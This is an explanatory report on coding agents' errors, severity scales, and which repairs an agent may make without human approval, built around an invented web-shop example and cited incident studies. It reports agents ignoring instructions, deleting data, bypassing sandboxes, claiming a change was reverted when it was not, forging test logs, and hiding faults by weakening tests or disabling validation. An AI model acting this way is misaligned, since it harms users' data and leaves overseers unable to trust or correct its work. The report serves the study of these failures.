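# Classifying AI-made errors by severity and deciding which ones an agent may fix without asking a human

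## How coding agents make, find and repair errors

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls outside services to complete a task. An error is either a fault in what the agent wrote or an action that departs from what the user wanted or allowed. Errors range from untidy formatting to deleted customer records and breaches of data-protection law. A repair is a further change or action meant to remove the error or its effects. Agents can make many repairs unaided, so the organisations that use them must decide which repairs to allow without human approval. A common method is to sort errors by severity, meaning how much harm an error does if left uncorrected, and assign a response to each class.

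Earlier AI tools only suggested code, which a programmer then accepted or rejected. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies the move from suggestion to execution as the main source of the failures it studies, because a model's mistake can now change code, settings or infrastructure before anyone has looked at it. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking how much data there was or warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

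### One task from request to production

The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a language model, a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and tools, running in a loop. A tool call is a request from the model that the program around it do something, such as list the files in a folder or run a command. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. The program carries out any tool call, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and control then returns to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

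In an invented example, a web shop sells garden supplies. Its developers wrote it in TypeScript, where indentation affects only readability, and it stores customers and orders in a database. One developer asks an agent to show tax as a separate line on invoices and to let customers save more than one delivery address.

The agent starts with the repository, the folder that holds all the project's files and their past versions. It searches for the code that builds invoices and the code that stores addresses, reads those files and edits them. The edits make up a diff, a line-by-line record of what the agent added and removed. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can access and whether they can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default Codex sandbox on a developer's own machine allows writing only in the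 current workspace and keeps network access off.

Next the agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that each run one part of the shop's code and compare the result with the expected one. One test fails because the new invoice function returns the tax as text where the rest of the code expects a number. The agent reads the error message, finds the line, changes it and reruns the tests, which now pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such work into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The phases blend into one another and repeat as needed.

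The extra delivery addresses need a place in the database, so the agent also writes a migration. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure, for instance by adding a table or removing a column, and moves the existing data to fit. The agent tries the script on a test database with a handful of made-up customers.

The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub, a code-hosting service, defines as a set of proposed changes that a repository's collaborators accept or reject. A colleague reads the diff, approves it and merges it into the shop's main code. The shop's deployment software installs the new version on the production system, the live one customers use, and runs the migration on the live database. From then on, any fault in the agent's work can affect real orders, money and personal data.

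Errors can enter at each of these steps. The agent may misread the request, guess at something it could have looked up, or lose an instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the earlier record with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may then be lost.

### Three responses to an error

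An automatic repair is one the agent makes alone, as it did when it corrected the tax function. Most automatic repairs happen inside the loop, between a failed check and the next run, but some products add further checks before the pull request is complete. GitHub says its Copilot cloud agent scans its own code for security flaws and leaked credentials, checks newly added libraries against a database of known vulnerabilities, has an automated reviewer examine the code, and then tries to fix any problems found. Automatic repair could also happen outside the sandbox, since an agent with access to the production system could correct a live fault there without being asked.

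The second response is confirmation, in which the agent asks a human before fixing the error. The agent may ask when a tool call would reach outside the sandbox. Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace, runs a command that needs the network, or calls any outside tool labeled "destructive". These rules depend on what an action touches, so they apply to repairs as to any other action. In some products, a separate model called a permission checker approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Confirmation can also happen at the pull request. Copilot cloud agent cannot merge its own work, and GitHub prevents the person who asked for the pull request from approving it.

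Teaching slides from UT Austin add an earlier checkpoint, at which the user reads the agent's plan before reading any diff. According to the slides, both checks can fail because people skim a plan when it sounds confident, then accept the diff because they liked the plan.

In a forced stop, the agent halts and hands the matter to a human. This can happen at any step, even after deployment, such as when the agent discovers that a migration has damaged live data. A user can also force a stop; in Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running command. Refusing a single action is weaker than a forced stop. OpenAI offers an automatic reviewer for Codex that denies actions rated as critical risk, but a denial blocks only that action. In a loop like the one Bolin describes, the model could request a different tool call to achieve the same result.

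Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents unable to complete a task often altered the environment, suppressed error messages or reported success without evidence, instead of stopping. One developer had told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code," but it modified a configuration file and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reversed the change and that the diff was clean, although the modification was still in place. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked in the production environment, and the resulting crash forced an emergency rollback. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence that it has repaired something, and the diff and a fresh test run are better evidence.

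### Why people cannot check every step

The traditional safeguard is code review, in which a second person reads the diff before the merge. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. But agents can write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

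Coding agents already write a lot of code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, respondents said that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. This figure is rough because respondents chose from broad bands, and the average shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to more than 100%. Usage also varied widely, with about 22% of developers having agents write more than four-fifths of their code.

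The effect on review is clearest at a single company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review filled the gap:

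| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. For example, a count of reverts would not capture a cloud bill that arrives six months later. The firm was also an unusually keen adopter with no limits on its AI spending, so other companies may see smaller changes.

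*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people review less of what AI writes. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. It was below 30% for accounts that submit very large volumes of pull requests, with or without AI.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. The publication LeadDev ran the survey, and a company that sells AI review tools sponsored it. About 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and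 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

Asking a human about every tool call would be even worse, because one request can produce hundreds of calls and people develop approval fatigue when they face too many prompts. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. To do that, an organisation needs a way to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones before anyone has read them closely.

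### Five errors in a web shop

Suppose that the agent's pull request for the garden shop contained five errors, and that a reviewer with a long queue approved it without comment. All five went live:

1. A badly indented file. The lines of the address form's code start at irregular depths. The form works as intended.
2. An unused import. The invoice file loads a library for handling dates, and no line in the file uses it.
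3. A rounding fault in invoice totals. The shop's rule is to add up the net prices and round the tax once. The agent's code rounds the tax on each line and then adds. For three different packets of seed at €1.02 each, with tax at 20%, the correct tax is €0.61 and the total €3.67. The agent's code makes it €0.60 and €3.66.
4. A migration that dropped a column of customer data. While moving addresses to their new table, the script removed the column in which customers had typed delivery notes, such as which neighbour takes in parcels. It did not copy the notes first.
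5. Customers' personal data in a log sent to an outside company. While tracing the failed test, the agent added a line that writes each complete order, with name, email and home address, to the shop's log, the running record of what the software does. It left the line in. The shop sends its logs to an outside company that stores them and makes them searchable.

The test suite passed despite all five errors. Its invoice tests use one item each, and both ways of rounding give the same figure for a single item. The made-up customers in the test database had no delivery notes, so the tests could not reveal that notes were being lost. No test checked the log, and a scanner for leaked credentials would have missed the home address there because it searches for passwords and keys. A linter, a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes, would have caught the indentation and the import,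 but this shop does not run one.

The next morning the developer asks the agent to review the release, and it finds all five errors. It could reformat the file and delete the import with two small edits. It could correct the rounding just as quickly, though the invoices sent overnight would keep their wrong totals until somebody reissued them. Deleting the logging line would stop the flow of personal data, but the outside company would still have what it had already received. For the delivery notes, the agent could write a second migration that puts the column back, but the column would be empty. It could instead restore the whole database from the backup made before the release. That would bring back the notes but erase every order placed since, which could do more damage than the original error. Both the error and the agent's proposed repair therefore need classifying.

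## Kinds of error and degrees of severity

Researchers who study faults in AI-written software usually classify them by what went wrong, such as a syntax mistake, a misread request or a deleted file. This kind of classification, called a taxonomy, helps people who build agents because faults of the same kind often have the same cause. But an organisation deciding whether an agent may fix a fault without asking a human also needs to know how much harm the fault can do, which is hard to judge from its kind.

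### From faulty code to harmful actions

The first taxonomies date from when models wrote code but did nothing else with it. Researchers found ten recurring patterns in 333 bugs from the output of three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex (an older model, not OpenAI's coding agent of the same name). Some were slips in the program text, such as syntax errors and wrong input types. In others, the model misread the request, overlooked an unusual case or used an object that did not exist.

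Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 72 studies of this kind. They describe quality problems including faulty logic, duplicated code, inconsistent style, slow programs and security flaws. They also describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers said which bugs gave them trouble. Syntax errors were among the easiest to fix. Misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked edge cases were hard to diagnose. Misunderstandings were also hard to fix, because the developer had to prompt the model again or do a lot of manual work. The survey measured the trouble bugs give a developer, which can differ from the harm they do. For example, the garden shop's rounding fault came from an unconfirmed assumption and is hard to spot, but it changes the example invoice by only one cent.

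A coding agent can do harm without writing faulty code, in ways that none of the ten bug patterns describes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised the agent was destroying the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data.

Later taxonomies cover actions as well as code. *Wink* (2026) builds its own taxonomy from developers' work with agents inside a company. It also lists several earlier ones, some of which separate errors of reasoning, planning and execution, while others start from GitHub issues or deal with coordination between agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents by the stage of the interaction and by how autonomous the agent was. Its definitions took more than sixteen rounds of revision to settle, so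 the borders between kinds are not obvious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, records how an event came to light separately from whether anyone suffered a real consequence. The first does not determine the second, since a failure in live use may hurt nobody and a controlled test on a live system can harm a third party.

The mix of errors is also changing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent per user message. The share of episodes involving faulty code fell, while the shares in which the agent broke instructions or reported its progress inaccurately rose.

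### What went wrong in 547 reported incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas classified each incident they studied by kind and severity. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and requests) from the repositories of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety problem, which reduced the pool to 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547, excluding setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no effect on operations.

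From these incidents and 185 research papers they derived 33 types of risk in seven groups. Six of the groups are system safety, security and privacy, functional integrity, trust and transparency, maintainability, and behavioural alignment. The seventh covers matters such as biased code and copyright. The largest types were:

| Type of risk | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
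| Constraint and instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Got around access controls or left its sandbox | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
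| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposed credentials or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Insecure practices | Wrote working code with a security weakness | 41 | 7.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several types. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" and "fabrication" to describe the agent's output and make no claim about intent. Researchers had paid little attention to the three most common types. Only two of the 185 papers dealt with any of them, while ten dealt with copyright violation, which appeared in only one incident.

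The most common contributing factor, in 244 incidents, was that the agent put its main task ahead of a restriction the user had set. In another 141, the agent handled something sensitive as if it were ordinary. One developer, for example, asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a network request, which left them in an outside service's logs. The garden shop's agent made a similar mistake when it logged customers' details.

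Al Hasan and Biswas then scored each incident from 1 to 5, taking into account both the damage and the work needed to put it right:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code, or wasting $2,400 on cloud services |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual work | Inventing a history of code changes to conceal errors |
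| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Getting past failing tests by commenting out security logic |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Restructuring code without a good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | An untidy layout with no immediate effect |

They rated 150 of the 547 incidents critical and 176 high, about 60% in total. The most common consequence was a system that stopped working properly, in 411 incidents. Data loss occurred in 170, a security breach in 101, a financial loss in 48 and a legal or compliance risk in 11. Some incidents had more than one of these consequences.

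Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Of the bug-fixing incidents, 65.1% scored 4 or 5 for severity, as did 68.4% of the setup incidents. In documentation and optimisation, more than half scored 3 or lower. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the difference to write access, since an agent needs to change files and settings to fix a bug but can often explain code by reading it.

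### What incident reports leave out

People file a public report when an agent deletes their work, but rarely when it leaves an unused import behind. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this, and their own filter also removed bugs with no operational effect. The 60% is therefore the share of severe cases among confirmed safety incidents, not among all the errors an agent makes.

The same problem affects the comparison between tasks. Bug fixing may top the list only because developers ask agents to fix so many bugs. The share of severe outcomes within each task is better evidence because it does not depend directly on how common the task is, but it still depends on which failures people report. The incidents are also fairly old, mostly from the second half of 2025. Reports of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, possibly because newer models could take in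 more text at once.

Ordinary sessions look very different. In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved easily reversed damage. Just 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as finalising a release without confirmation or deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. In nine of these 11, the damage had spread beyond the code and the local setup to the state of the whole project or to outside systems.

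These figures come from sessions in which a developer was working with the agent. In 91% of the episodes whose resolution was recorded, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the low damage rate as proof that agents are safe, since developers were catching errors before they spread. An agent working overnight unsupervised might do worse. The sample is also limited to developers who chose to make their logs public.

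Many errors never reach the developer. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program for which Claude models wrote all the code. In 14.3% of the instances where the AI generated code, the code contained an error that the program's tests caught before the AI committed the change. Leith also checked the AI's replies to the user and found at least one factual error in roughly one of every four or five. This is a single project, but it gives an idea of how many errors occur without an incident report.

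No single figure can therefore serve as the normal rate of severe errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the proportions in a failure taxonomy reflect the tasks, tools and permissions studied, and that another repository may have a different pattern. An organisation would need to count its own errors. Even then it would miss some, such as the garden shop's rounding fault, which nobody had objected to or reported on the day it went live.

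### What severity means

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it, so rating it also requires deciding whose harm counts and over what period. The unnecessary cloud database would have cost $4,500 if it had been left in place for a year. A large company might not notice that amount, but a small garden shop might lose a good part of its profit.

The definition covers potential as well as actual harm. In one incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and wrongly concluded that a website's login system was broken. It proposed deleting working code and rebuilding a feature that already existed. The proposal itself harmed nobody, but carrying it out would have broken a live system. An organisation that recorded only actual damage would classify this error as harmless and would not learn from it.

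People often confuse severity with three other properties:

- **Likelihood** is the chance that an error occurs or leads to harm. Deleting the customer database is equally severe whether agents do it once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand.
- **Detectability** is how easily someone can notice the error before it does much harm. A linter would have made the garden shop's bad indentation easier to detect, but no less or more severe.
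- **Priority** is the order in which people deal with errors. The rounding fault becomes more urgent the day before the shop files its tax return, although each invoice is still wrong by the same amount.

Severity and likelihood together determine risk. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has engineers rate the two separately and then look up the risk level in a matrix. A catastrophic accident with a remote chance of happening and a marginal accident that happens frequently both get the risk level "serious". They call for different precautions, but the risk level alone doesn't distinguish them.

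### Three severity scales compared

MIL-STD-882E defines severity as the size of an accident's potential consequences, including death, injury, damage to property or the environment, and financial loss. The standard has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and negligible if it would cause no more than minor injuries, minimal environmental damage and losses below $100,000.

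Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the national vulnerability database, describes CVSS as a measure of severity that "is not a measure of risk". But the base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw as well as the harm that would result. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, this score assumes the worst about current threats and the system containing the flaw. Users can then adjust it to their own situation.

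| | Al Hasan and Biswas | MIL-STD-882E | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rate | An incident with a coding agent | A possible accident | A security flaw |
| Levels | 1 to 5 | Four categories | 0 to 10 |
| Likelihood | Not rated | Rated separately | Ease of attack affects the score |
| Ease of recovery | Affects the score | Matters only for environmental damage | Recorded outside the score |

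The three scales rate the oversized cloud database differently because they serve different purposes. Al Hasan and Biswas use it as an example of critical harm because they were grading software incidents, and $2,400 is a lot for one developer to lose. The same loss is negligible under MIL-STD-882E, which also has to cover exploding munitions. CVSS doesn't score it because an oversized database is not a security flaw. An organisation that borrows a scale should therefore replace its thresholds with amounts that matter to its own business and customers.

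Another weakness of the five-point scale is that its levels measure different things. Levels 1 and 2 depend on the kind of error, with level 1 for style and level 2 for maintainability. "Silent" at level 3 describes how hard an error is to detect, and levels 4 and 5 differ in whether anyone can recover from the damage. A small but permanent loss could therefore rank above a huge one that takes months to repair.

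Choosing between the top two levels can be hard. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes how an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company whose software vehicle-rental businesses use. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, then began rebuilding the missing records from payment histories, calendar entries and customer emails. Meanwhile, people were turning up to collect vehicles that had no booking on record. The error was "severe but recoverable" for bookings that someone could reconstruct, but irreversible for those that left no trace. An organisation could avoid this problem by scoring the size of the harm separately from the chance of recovery.

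### Why the kind of error does not settle its severity

In Python, unlike the garden shop's TypeScript, indentation determines which lines belong together. The following invented script goes through a shop's orders and deletes those that staff created for testing:

```python
for order in orders:
    if order.is_test:
        log(order)
        delete(order)
```

Moving the last line four spaces to the left gives this:

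```python
for order in orders:
    if order.is_test:
        log(order)
    delete(order)
```

The script no longer checks whether an order is a test before deleting it, so it deletes every order in the list. Python reports an error for many badly indented files, which alerts the developer, but it runs this one normally. A rule that let an agent fix "formatting" without asking would cover both this error and the garden shop's untidy address form. It would also let an agent introduce such an error while tidying up.

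Other kinds of error vary just as widely in severity. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common kind was breaking an explicit instruction. Some agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Others put users' data at risk by running destructive commands on cloud infrastructure. An organisation that gave all broken instructions the same rating would treat an unwanted question as seriously as a risk to users' data.

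The kind of error gives some indication of its severity. About 25% of the episodes with faulty code caused damage to the system, compared with 8.5% of all episodes. An organisation could reasonably start with a more cautious rating for faulty code than for a misread request. But about three in four faulty-code episodes caused no such damage, so someone still has to look at each case.

An obvious crash can also do less damage than a small fault that goes unnoticed. Suppose the garden shop's checkout crashes and the shop loses €200 an hour. Customers complain at once and the developer restores the previous version within 15 minutes, so the shop loses €50. Now suppose another fault silently costs the shop €2 a day and nobody notices for six months, by which time the shop has lost about €365. The crash is more severe by the definition above, because it would cost €4,800 a day if left unfixed,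 but the silent fault does more damage because it lasts so much longer. A shop that recorded only severity would miss this, while one that treated every silent fault as severe would overstate the severity of minor faults.

Silent faults can also be serious in themselves. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines code that passed its tests after an agent repaired it but still had a security weakness. The paper classifies how each failure came about and separately rates the weakness from low to critical. Both labels are necessary because the same family of weakness could arise in several ways.

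The cloud database incident is an example of what Al Hasan and Biswas call resource overprovisioning, which means setting up more computing capacity than the task needs. They found only two such incidents. The cost of such an error is hard to judge from its kind alone. If the agent had chosen a plan that was $5 a month too expensive, the developer would have lost $30 in six months, and probably nobody would have reported it.

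### Rating the five errors in the web shop

The garden shop's five errors could receive the following scores on the five-point scale, taking the harm to both the shop and its customers into account:

| Error | Score | Main reason | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly indented file | 1 | The form works as intended | A language in which indentation has meaning |
| Unused import | 1 | No line uses the library | A security flaw in the library |
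| Rounding fault | 2 | The amounts are tiny | The number of invoices and the tax rules |
| Dropped column of delivery notes | 4 | The notes survive only in a backup | The age of the backup and the content of the notes |
| Personal data in an outside log | 4 | Another company already has the data | Who can read the log, and for how long |

Only the first score is easy to defend. Some programmers would give the import a 2 because it makes the code harder to maintain, even though it looks equally harmless. If the agent had to add the library to the project, the shop also has one more piece of outside software to keep up to date.

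The rounding fault can cause only limited financial harm. Rounding the tax on one line changes it by at most half a cent, so a ten-line invoice can be off by at most five cents. The errors on 20,000 such invoices a year would total at most €1,000, and only if they all went in the same direction. That supports level 2. However, the fault is silent and affects official documents, which fits level 3 better. An accountant might rate it higher still, because incorrect tax on an invoice can create legal duties regardless of the amount.

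Dropping the column is a destructive operation, and many people would rate any loss of customer data as critical. The backup from before the release is a reason to rate the error a 4, since someone could recover the notes with enough manual work. One could also argue for a 3 because the notes are only a convenience. Without them, a few parcels may be left on the wrong doorstep, and customers can type their notes in again. The error would be a 5 if the script had deleted the only copy of the customers' addresses, because the shop could then no longer deliver its orders.

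The logging line is the hardest to rate. No customer has noticed anything, and the outside company may never look at the data. Based on visible damage alone, the error might get a 2. But the shop cannot be sure of getting every copy back, which suggests a 5, and the harm grows with each order the shop logs. If a thief got into the log, customers could face fraud or unwanted visitors at home. Two careful people could easily disagree about the rating, and Tang and colleagues' human annotators agreed less often on the severity of damage than on most other labels. The shop can narrow the range by finding out who at the outside company can search the log, how long the company keeps the entries and whether anyone has already opened them.

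## The risk of the repair as distinct from the severity of the error

The garden shop's bad indentation and unused import both got a severity score of 1. The shop might therefore let its agent repair anything with that score without asking. The reasoning would go like this:

1. This error is minor.
2. Repairing a minor error is a minor act.
3. Minor acts need no human approval.
4. So the agent may repair this error alone.

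An error is minor if it does little harm when nobody corrects it. Repairing it is a minor act only if the agent would also do little harm by getting the repair wrong, which is not always the case.

Repair risk is the chance that a repair goes wrong, multiplied by the loss if it does. Suppose the date library in the invoice file also sets the shop's time zone when it loads, and the code that dates invoices relies on this setting. The import still looks useless, but deleting it would put the wrong date on orders placed around midnight. If one such deletion in 100 goes wrong and correcting the invoices costs €300, the repair risk is €3, while leaving the import in place costs almost nothing.

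The logging line that sends customers' details to an outside company scored 4, but no other code depends on it. If deleting it causes trouble one time in 1,000, and the trouble costs €100, the repair risk is 10 cents.

| | Low repair risk | High repair risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minor error | Reindenting the TypeScript address form | Deleting an import whose library changes a setting when it loads |
| Severe error | Deleting the line that logs customers' details | Restoring last night's backup to recover delivery notes, which erases every order placed since |

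A rule based on severity alone would let the agent delete the import without asking a human. It would also make the agent wait for a human before deleting the logging line, while more addresses went to the outside company.

A minor error usually needs only a small edit, so the severity of an error is a rough guide to the risk of repairing it, but small edits can go wrong too. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tried to tidy up agents' patches, which are sets of changes meant to fix a problem or add a feature. The patches all worked, but some contained code that the task did not need. The researchers automatically removed each block of code that the tests visible to the agent did not require. This got rid of about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks removed were in fact needed, and about 11% of the tidied patches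 no longer solved the original problem.

### How older tools choose which fixes run unattended

Compilers and linters faced this choice before coding agents did. The compiler for the programming language Rust, which turns source code into a runnable program, suggests fixes for faults it reports. Each suggestion carries one of four labels, which Rust's *Enum Applicability* defines as follows:

- MachineApplicable: the fix is definitely what the user intended, or it keeps the exact meaning of the code. Tools should apply it automatically.
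- MaybeIncorrect: the fix may be what the user intended, but this is uncertain.
- HasPlaceholders: the fix has gaps that the user must fill in.
- Unspecified: nobody has determined which of the other labels fits.

None of these labels depends on severity. An error that stops the program from compiling can have a MachineApplicable fix, while a minor style issue can have an uncertain one. The user's intention matters for code that does not compile, because that code has no behaviour to preserve.

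ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, distinguishes fixes, which it can apply automatically, from suggestions, which a developer applies by hand. ESLint's *Custom Rules* advises rule writers to offer a suggestion instead of an automatic fix when a change might break the program or alter what it does, or when there are several valid repairs. For example, a piece of text may contain an unnecessary backslash. Deleting it keeps the current behaviour, while doubling it puts a real backslash into the text, and only the developer knows which is right. ESLint labels the kind of fault separately, distinguishing code that may cause an error from code that merely looks untidy.

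Ruff, a Python linter made by the company Astral, labels its fixes safe or unsafe. According to Astral's *The Ruff Linter*, an unsafe fix could change what the program does when it runs, remove comments, or both. Ruff applies only safe fixes by default. It also has a trial feature that ranks groups of rules by severity, but this ranking is separate from the safety label and determines which faults Ruff looks for. Astral gives removing unused imports as an example of a safe fix, which it is for most imports. A Python project with an import like the garden shop's could tell Ruff to treat that rule's fixes as unsafe.

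Some formatters also check their own results. Black, a formatter for Python, compares the program's syntax tree before and after reformatting. A syntax tree records the structure of a program, including which instructions belong to which loop or condition. The comparison would catch the indentation change in the earlier order-deleting script, because that change takes the delete instruction out of its condition. The check slows Black down, and users can switch it off.

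Some of these tools' fixes can be applied without supervision because they preserve behaviour or, in Rust's case, because the intention is certain. But a fix that preserves behaviour cannot correct a bug in that behaviour. If the order-deleting script had the wrong indentation from the start, Black would leave the fault in place.

### A lint fix that changes behaviour

One of Ruff's rules looks for Python code that builds a whole list only to use its first item. The only fault is wasted time and memory. In Astral's demonstration, getting the first of about 100 million numbers took 1.69 seconds before the fix and about 71 billionths of a second after it.

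An invented script uses the slow method to find a shop's first order of the day:

```python
try:
    first_order = list(todays_orders)[0]
except IndexError:
    first_order = None
```

If there are no orders, Python raises an IndexError because an empty list has no first item. The script handles this by setting `first_order` to `None`, meaning that there is no order. Ruff's fix changes one line:

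```python
try:
    first_order = next(iter(todays_orders))
except IndexError:
    first_order = None
```

Both versions find the same order on a normal day. But on a day without orders, the new version raises a different error, StopIteration. The script does not handle that error, so it crashes.

The rule's page, Astral's *unnecessary-iterable-allocation-for-first-element (RUF015)*, describes another difference. The old code reads every item before it returns the first, while the new code stops after one. If reading an order also marks it as received, the new code would leave the remaining orders unmarked until other code read them. Ruff labels the fix unsafe for both reasons. A test with one sample order would miss both problems.

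### Repairs that hide the error

A coding agent's repairs have no comparable guarantee. Most bug fixes have to change behaviour, and no tool can check in general that they change only what the developer wanted. The agent's own advice is not a reliable guide either. In the single project that Leith studied, Claude's statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a fix to the design.

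An evasive repair removes the sign of an error but leaves the error itself. When the garden shop's tax test failed because a function returned text instead of a number, the agent corrected the function. It could instead have removed the error message in one of these ways:

- Masking the failure: the agent adds code that catches the error and carries on with a tax of zero.
- Weakening the test: the agent changes the test to accept text, or marks it to be skipped.
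- Commenting out validation: the agent disables the check that rejects a tax amount if it is not a number.

Each of these could turn a fault that developers would notice into a silent one. The evasive repair would then leave the shop worse off than making no repair, because wrong invoices could go out for months.

Agents also remove useful code when they edit beyond the request. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over 65% of their incidents arose in bug fixing and setup. They describe an agent that deleted the code for a username filter against the user's wishes because the filter had triggered its safety rules. The deletion of some 3,000 lines, which they rated critical, happened during a long debugging session. It destroyed 23 days of work, and the agent's replacement code did not function.

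Beyond these individual cases, Goel and colleagues measured unneeded edits in 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass.

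On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a set of larger tasks, the shares were about 20% for agents and 22% for developers. Agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation.

Agents left more unneeded code than developers did under a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers checked further, 89% changed what the program did, with some causing errors on certain inputs and others suppressing them. The share of unneeded code had no clear relationship with the share of problems a model solved on SWE-bench Verified, but on DeepSWE the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more of it.

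### How often agents break working code

A regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. Goel and colleagues studied only patches that passed their tests, so their figures do not measure how often regressions occur. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) measured this by giving 100 of the SWE-bench Verified problems to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. They ran the experiment once with a standard prompt, once with an added instruction to write tests before the code, and once with that instruction plus a map of the existing tests that each change might affect.

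| | Standard prompt | Told to write tests first | Also given the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke every such test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

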